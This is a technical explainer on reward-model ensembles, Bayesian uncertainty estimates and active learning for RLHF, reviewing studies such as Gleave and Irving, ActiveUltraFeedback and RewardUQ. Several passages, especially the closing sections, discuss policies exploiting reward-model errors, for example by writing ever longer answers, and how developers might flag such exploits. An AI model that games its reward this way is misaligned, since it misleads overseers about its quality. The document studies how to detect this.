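A developer with enough compute for several small reward models should first try a larger one. Ensembles make more sense when the reward model is already as large as the developer can fine-tune, or when a decision depends on knowing where the members disagree. At that point, extra heads or a Bayesian last layer add the least compute, because they need only one training run and one pass per response. Averaging the weights of several models also needs only one pass per response, but it takes several training runs.

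### Use in released models

Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings at the reward-modelling stage and at two later stages of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper does not report how much the averaging helped. Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the model's sources of reward.

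*Gemma* (2024), which covers the first Gemma models, describes fitting a reward function to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, but does not mention an ensemble or averaging in its account of RLHF. To limit reward exploitation, Google instead had a large model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models.

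## Does disagreement within an ensemble show where the reward is uncertain?

Developers use disagreement between ensemble members for two purposes. In active learning, they ask people to label the comparisons on which the members disagree most, hoping to learn more from each label. They also use disagreement to flag scores they shouldn't trust, so that they can lower the reward or have a person check the response.

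Labelling can take enough time to make active learning attractive. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work.

For active learning, disagreement only has to rank comparisons roughly by how much their labels would change the reward model, because a developer who overlooks some useful comparisons still has plenty of others. When disagreement is used to flag unreliable scores, it has to indicate how wrong a score is, including on responses unlike any that people have labelled. Overlooking an error is more serious than overlooking a useful comparison, because the policy may find and exploit the error.

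### Doubt that labels can remove

Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give response A a 50% chance of being preferred to response B. For another pair of responses, one member predicts 10% and the other 90%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the two pairs were equally uncertain.

*RewardUQ* sets out a standard way to separate them. If p_k is member k's prediction and p̄ is the average of K members, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

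$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

An ensemble's uncertainty about a label has two parts. Disagreement between members estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the randomness that the members predict in the label itself estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

| Members' predictions | Total variance | Disagreement | Expected randomness | Prediction after one label for A |
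|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 82% |

The last column treats the two members as equally likely hypotheses. If the labeler picks A, the member that predicted 90% becomes nine times as credible as the one that predicted 10%, and the weighted prediction rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. When both members predict 50%, the label doesn't change their weights, so the prediction stays at 50% and paying for more labels on that pair would be a waste.

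This conclusion assumes that the members agree because people are split. They might also agree because none of them has learned anything about the pair. As in the anchoring example, an ordinary L2 penalty gives every member a weight of zero on a feature that no label has tested, so they all predict 50%. Disagreement would then be zero even though labels would be very useful.

The two purposes also call for different measures of disagreement. Suppose one member gives A a margin of 4 over B and another gives it a margin of 8. They predict that people will choose A 98.2% and 99.97% of the time, so a label would add almost no information, and the spread of predicted choices is the suitable measure for active learning. But during PPO, a difference of 4 points in the reward could have a large effect on the policy, so flagging is better based on the spread of scores.

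### A negative result on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested active learning on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They built their reward models from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They started each ensemble member from the same pretrained network with a different random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. To make the members differ more, they gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, chosen at random for each member.

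In the main test, the algorithm repeatedly looked at 16 random comparisons and picked one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. The researchers compared four ways of picking:

- Random choice.
- Uncertainty sampling, which picks the comparison whose predicted chance is closest to 50%.
- Variance, which picks the comparison on which the members' predicted chances vary most.
- Thompson sampling, which chooses a member at random and picks the option with the highest reward according to that member.

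None of the methods significantly beat random choice over five runs. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate set of news summaries. The failure of uncertainty sampling is easy to explain, because a prediction near 50% often means that people disagree. Gleave and Irving think this kind of uncertainty varied so much between pairs that it often obscured epistemic uncertainty. Picking pairs by variance should have avoided that problem, so its failure is more surprising.

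The experiment, however, left little room for improvement. A 417-million-parameter reward model trained on all 92,858 comparisons matched only 61.8% of the test labels (95% interval ±3 points). Even an excellent choice of 4,096 labels would probably not have done much better than that, and five runs could easily miss a gain of about a point. Gleave and Irving also point out that their algorithm could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, and new pairs might have been more informative.

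### How well disagreement tracked the error

To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment in which they knew the right answers. They trained one reward model on the full set of human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this data and measured each ensemble's error on each test comparison as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true probabilities.

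The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. If the two are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time. A developer who flagged the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would catch about a quarter of the worst tenth of errors, whereas flagging at random would catch a tenth of them. This would help direct a human reviewer, but it would leave most of the serious errors unflagged.

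The low correlation is weaker evidence against the ensembles than it looks, because even perfect uncertainty estimates would not give a correlation of 1. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation that varies between comparisons and lies within a factor of 1.65 of its median for about two-thirds of them. Even the exact standard deviations would then have a rank correlation of only a little under 0.5 with the size of the actual errors, because a very uncertain prediction is sometimes right by luck. We can't tell how close the ensembles came to the best possible result without knowing how much the true uncertainty varied.

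### Was shared pretraining the cause?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. They describe a trade-off in which fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained network, but this also keeps the members similar. They suggest pretraining several language models or, extrapolating from their results, using ensembles with thousands of members.

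The small number of members was probably part of the trouble. With three members and normally distributed predictions, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of 100%, so the ranking of comparisons by disagreement is mostly noise. With 42 members, this error falls to 22%. Noise in the variance can therefore explain some of the correlation's rise from 0.25 to 0.36, but it is unlikely to explain why the correlation was still so low with 42 members.

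The best later support comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that separately pretrained reward models revealed about twice as much overrating in a top-ranked summary as reward models with the same pretraining. We would expect this if shared pretraining hides errors. The direct check would be to repeat the correlation test with separately pretrained ensemble members, but nobody seems to have done this.

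Other results suggest that similarity between members is only part of the problem. In *RewardUQ*, methods that keep the language model frozen did better when they started from a network already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Ensemble members that started from this network shared even more training history than Gleave and Irving's did. A good shared starting point can apparently matter more than diversity, at least by the measures that *RewardUQ* uses.

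### Robots trained from scratch

Active learning has a better record with small networks that start from random weights. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that choosing queries by disagreement sometimes hurt, but Gleave and Irving read those results as an improvement in around three-quarters of the tasks. In a more careful comparison, part of the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs for each of six ways to choose queries.

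| Method | How it chooses pairs of clips |
|---|---|
| Uniform | At random |
| Disagreement | Highest variance among three reward models |
| Entropy | Prediction of a single reward model closest to 50% |
| Coverage | Pairs spread as widely as possible over the robot's states |
| Disagreement and coverage | A widely spread selection from the pairs with high disagreement |
| Entropy and coverage | A widely spread selection from the pairs with high entropy |

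Selecting queries by disagreement or entropy worked best. Coverage did no better than random choice and made selection slower. Lee and colleagues report the results as curves for budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, and do not calculate how many labels the better methods saved.

They also counted how often the Equal teacher declared a tie, which it does when two clips earn similar rewards. Choosing pairs of clips by disagreement or entropy produced more ties than the other methods but still led to higher returns. The extra ties apparently did no harm, which fits the earlier result that this teacher was more useful than one that always picks a winner.

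This result supports asking for labels on uncertain pairs, but it is weak evidence for ensembles in particular, because the entropy of a single reward model also worked. Entropy can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a real split in opinion. That split is absent when a teacher always picks the clip with the higher reward, but people labelling summaries often disagree, which may be why uncertainty sampling helped with the teacher and not with the human labels. The comparison also covers only one task.

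### Choosing between responses from 30 language models

*RewardUQ* cites *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024) among the language-model studies that used uncertainty to get more from each label. That study used double Thompson sampling to choose the responses that people compare. The method draws a plausible reward for each response from the range that the ensemble allows and picks the response with the highest draw. It then repeats the draw to find a different response for the comparison, so both responses have a good chance of being the best available.

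In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this method against eight others, using many of the same settings for the ensemble. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen reward model estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The selection method being tested then picked two answers to compare, and the researchers updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

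The labels came from a large language model judge, Qwen3 235B, rather than people. Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table covers seven of the nine methods. Answer quality is the judge's average score out of 5. The policy's gain is the average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

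| Method | Which two answers it picks | Quality of preferred and rejected answers | Gain of policy | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst, after judging all 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Those of a large and a small Qwen3 model, with no judging | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | Those with the most uncertain comparison | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
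| Double Thompson sampling | Two that may be the best | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Those with the highest plausible chance that one beats the other | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

InfoMax is the closest equivalent to Gleave and Irving's variance method, because it considers only uncertainty. It improved the reward model by 0.019 more than random choice did, just short of the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. For training the policy, it was clearly worse than random choice. These results roughly match the negative result of 2022, even with a much stronger starting model and far more labels.

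InfoMax tended to pick answers from small, old models, whose quality was erratic. The ensemble's uncertainty about these answers was justified, but a policy learns little from comparing two mediocre answers. Double Thompson sampling picked excellent answers, but the rejected one was nearly as good as the preferred one, so the comparison gave DPO little to learn from.

DRTS and DeltaUCB did well because they selected for a large difference in quality. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons did better than policies trained on 60,000 comparisons chosen by random sampling, double Thompson sampling or InfoMax, a reduction of at least five-sixths in the number of labels. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen comparisons to match reward models trained on the full dataset without active selection.

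However, more than half of the average policy gain for both methods comes from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of which answers a judge prefers. The pipeline also has to generate 30 answers for every prompt, although a pool of the five largest and five smallest models remained competitive.

More seriously, the reward model results did not hold up when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds. The average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result of 0.278 for random choice. They had tuned the selection methods separately for policies and reward models, so different settings may explain the drop. The average policy gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random choice.

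It is also unclear how much disagreement contributed to the policy gains. If the uncertainty were zero, DeltaUCB would pick the two answers with the largest gap in predicted reward. None of the nine methods does this, so we can't separate the benefit of knowing the uncertainty from the benefit of a large gap. MaxMin, which uses the judge's scores and no uncertainty, gave similar results. The main advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB over MaxMin may be that they need judgements on two answers per prompt instead of 30.

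Comparisons with large gaps should also be less useful than close ones for training a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison with a margin of 4 carries about a fourteenth as much information about the margin as one with a margin of zero, because the winner is almost certain in advance. A policy can still benefit from training on a clearly good answer paired with a clearly bad one, even when the winner is obvious. A selection method that saves labels when training a policy may therefore save few when training a reward model.

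### Comparing four measures of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares the uncertainty estimates themselves, before anyone uses them to choose labels or train a policy. It covers four methods: 20 small networks on one frozen language model, eight low-rank adapters, 20 dropout passes through a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian last layer.

The researchers started with Qwen3 models, which are general language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already fine-tuned as reward models. The researchers trained on the datasets UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). All tests used RewardBench.

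Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define a range from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses do not overlap. For example, rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 give a confident prediction if βu is 0.4 for both responses, but not if it is 0.6. A useful method makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong.

*RewardUQ* combines these into a single ranking score. With W for the share of all predictions that are right, CT for the share that are confident and right, and CF for the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

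$$\frac{CT}{W + 0.2(1-W)} - \frac{CF}{(1-W) + 0.2W}$$

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of comparisons. It is confident and right on 60% of comparisons, and confident and wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.714 − 0.139, or 0.58. If it were confident in every prediction, the score would fall to 0.40, so the formula penalises overconfidence, as it should. But a reward model that is right 90% of the time and has no measure of uncertainty would score 0.62, so a high ranking can reflect accuracy as much as good uncertainty estimates.

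Two further measures test calibration, or how well predicted chances match what happens. If a reward model gives a 70% chance to each of a large group of choices, people should make about 70% of them. The expected calibration error groups predictions with similar chances and averages the gap between the predicted and actual shares. The bound calibration error does the same for the ends of the range, but counts a gap only when the actual share falls outside the range. If people choose A in 70% of cases, an upper limit of 65% adds to the error, but an upper limit of 75% or 99% adds nothing. A method can do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, which is one reason to also count confident predictions.

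No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size had the largest effect. The two methods that leave the language model frozen improved considerably with a Skywork model, because they depend entirely on its hidden states. With an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which let training change the language model.

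The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The share of predictions that were confident and right rose faster than the share that were confident and wrong fell. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated, with errors typically below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds, but the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

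Starting from a model already fine-tuned as a reward model is sensible and easy to do. Some of its measured advantage could be specific to RewardBench, though, since Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their reward models to that benchmark. *RewardUQ* also did not train any policies with these uncertainty estimates. The stated reason is that reinforcement learning would add other influences, making the estimates harder to judge alone. That is a fair way to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether the best one would keep a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

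### Why good calibration does not guarantee a warning

Calibration is averaged over the test comparisons. Suppose a reward model uses only length and always gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being preferred. If people prefer the longer answer in 70% of test pairs, the reward model is perfectly calibrated. A policy trained on it will write longer and longer answers. When answers get so long that people prefer the longer one only 20% of the time, the reward model will still predict 70%, and an ensemble of such models will agree on that prediction.

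An ensemble can also be well calibrated when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to individual errors. Gleave and Irving's ensembles predicted probabilities that were well calibrated overall, but disagreement was only weakly related to the error on each comparison. Averaging can produce sensible probabilities for a whole group of comparisons without showing which predictions in the group are wrong.

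Testing on a different dataset is only a partial remedy, because it may still be much easier than testing on a trained policy. Gleave and Irving trained on summaries of Reddit posts and also tested on summaries of news articles. Their largest reward model matched 65.9% of the labels on news and 64.8% on Reddit, so the switch to news did not make the task noticeably harder. A trained policy is a much harsher test because training pushes it towards responses that the reward model overrates.

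Methods whose reward models share a frozen language model are especially likely to miss an exploit, since they can't distinguish answers that the language model represents in the same way. Separately trained networks may differ more, but Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that whole ensembles rewarded.

High disagreement is a good reason to check a response, but the ensemble's members can share an error, so their agreement is not a good reason to trust the response. A developer who can collect 200 new labels during policy training could spend half on the responses with the most disagreement and half on a random sample. If the policy has learned an exploit that affects 5% of its responses, the 100 random responses have a more than 99% chance of including at least one example, whether or not the members agree about it. For an exploit that affects 1% of responses, the chance is 63%.

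The random half is also the only part that can give a fair estimate of the reward model's accuracy. Pairs with high disagreement are usually harder than average, so accuracy on them would make the model look worse than it is. The model could also appear to get worse during training only because the selection method got better at finding hard pairs.
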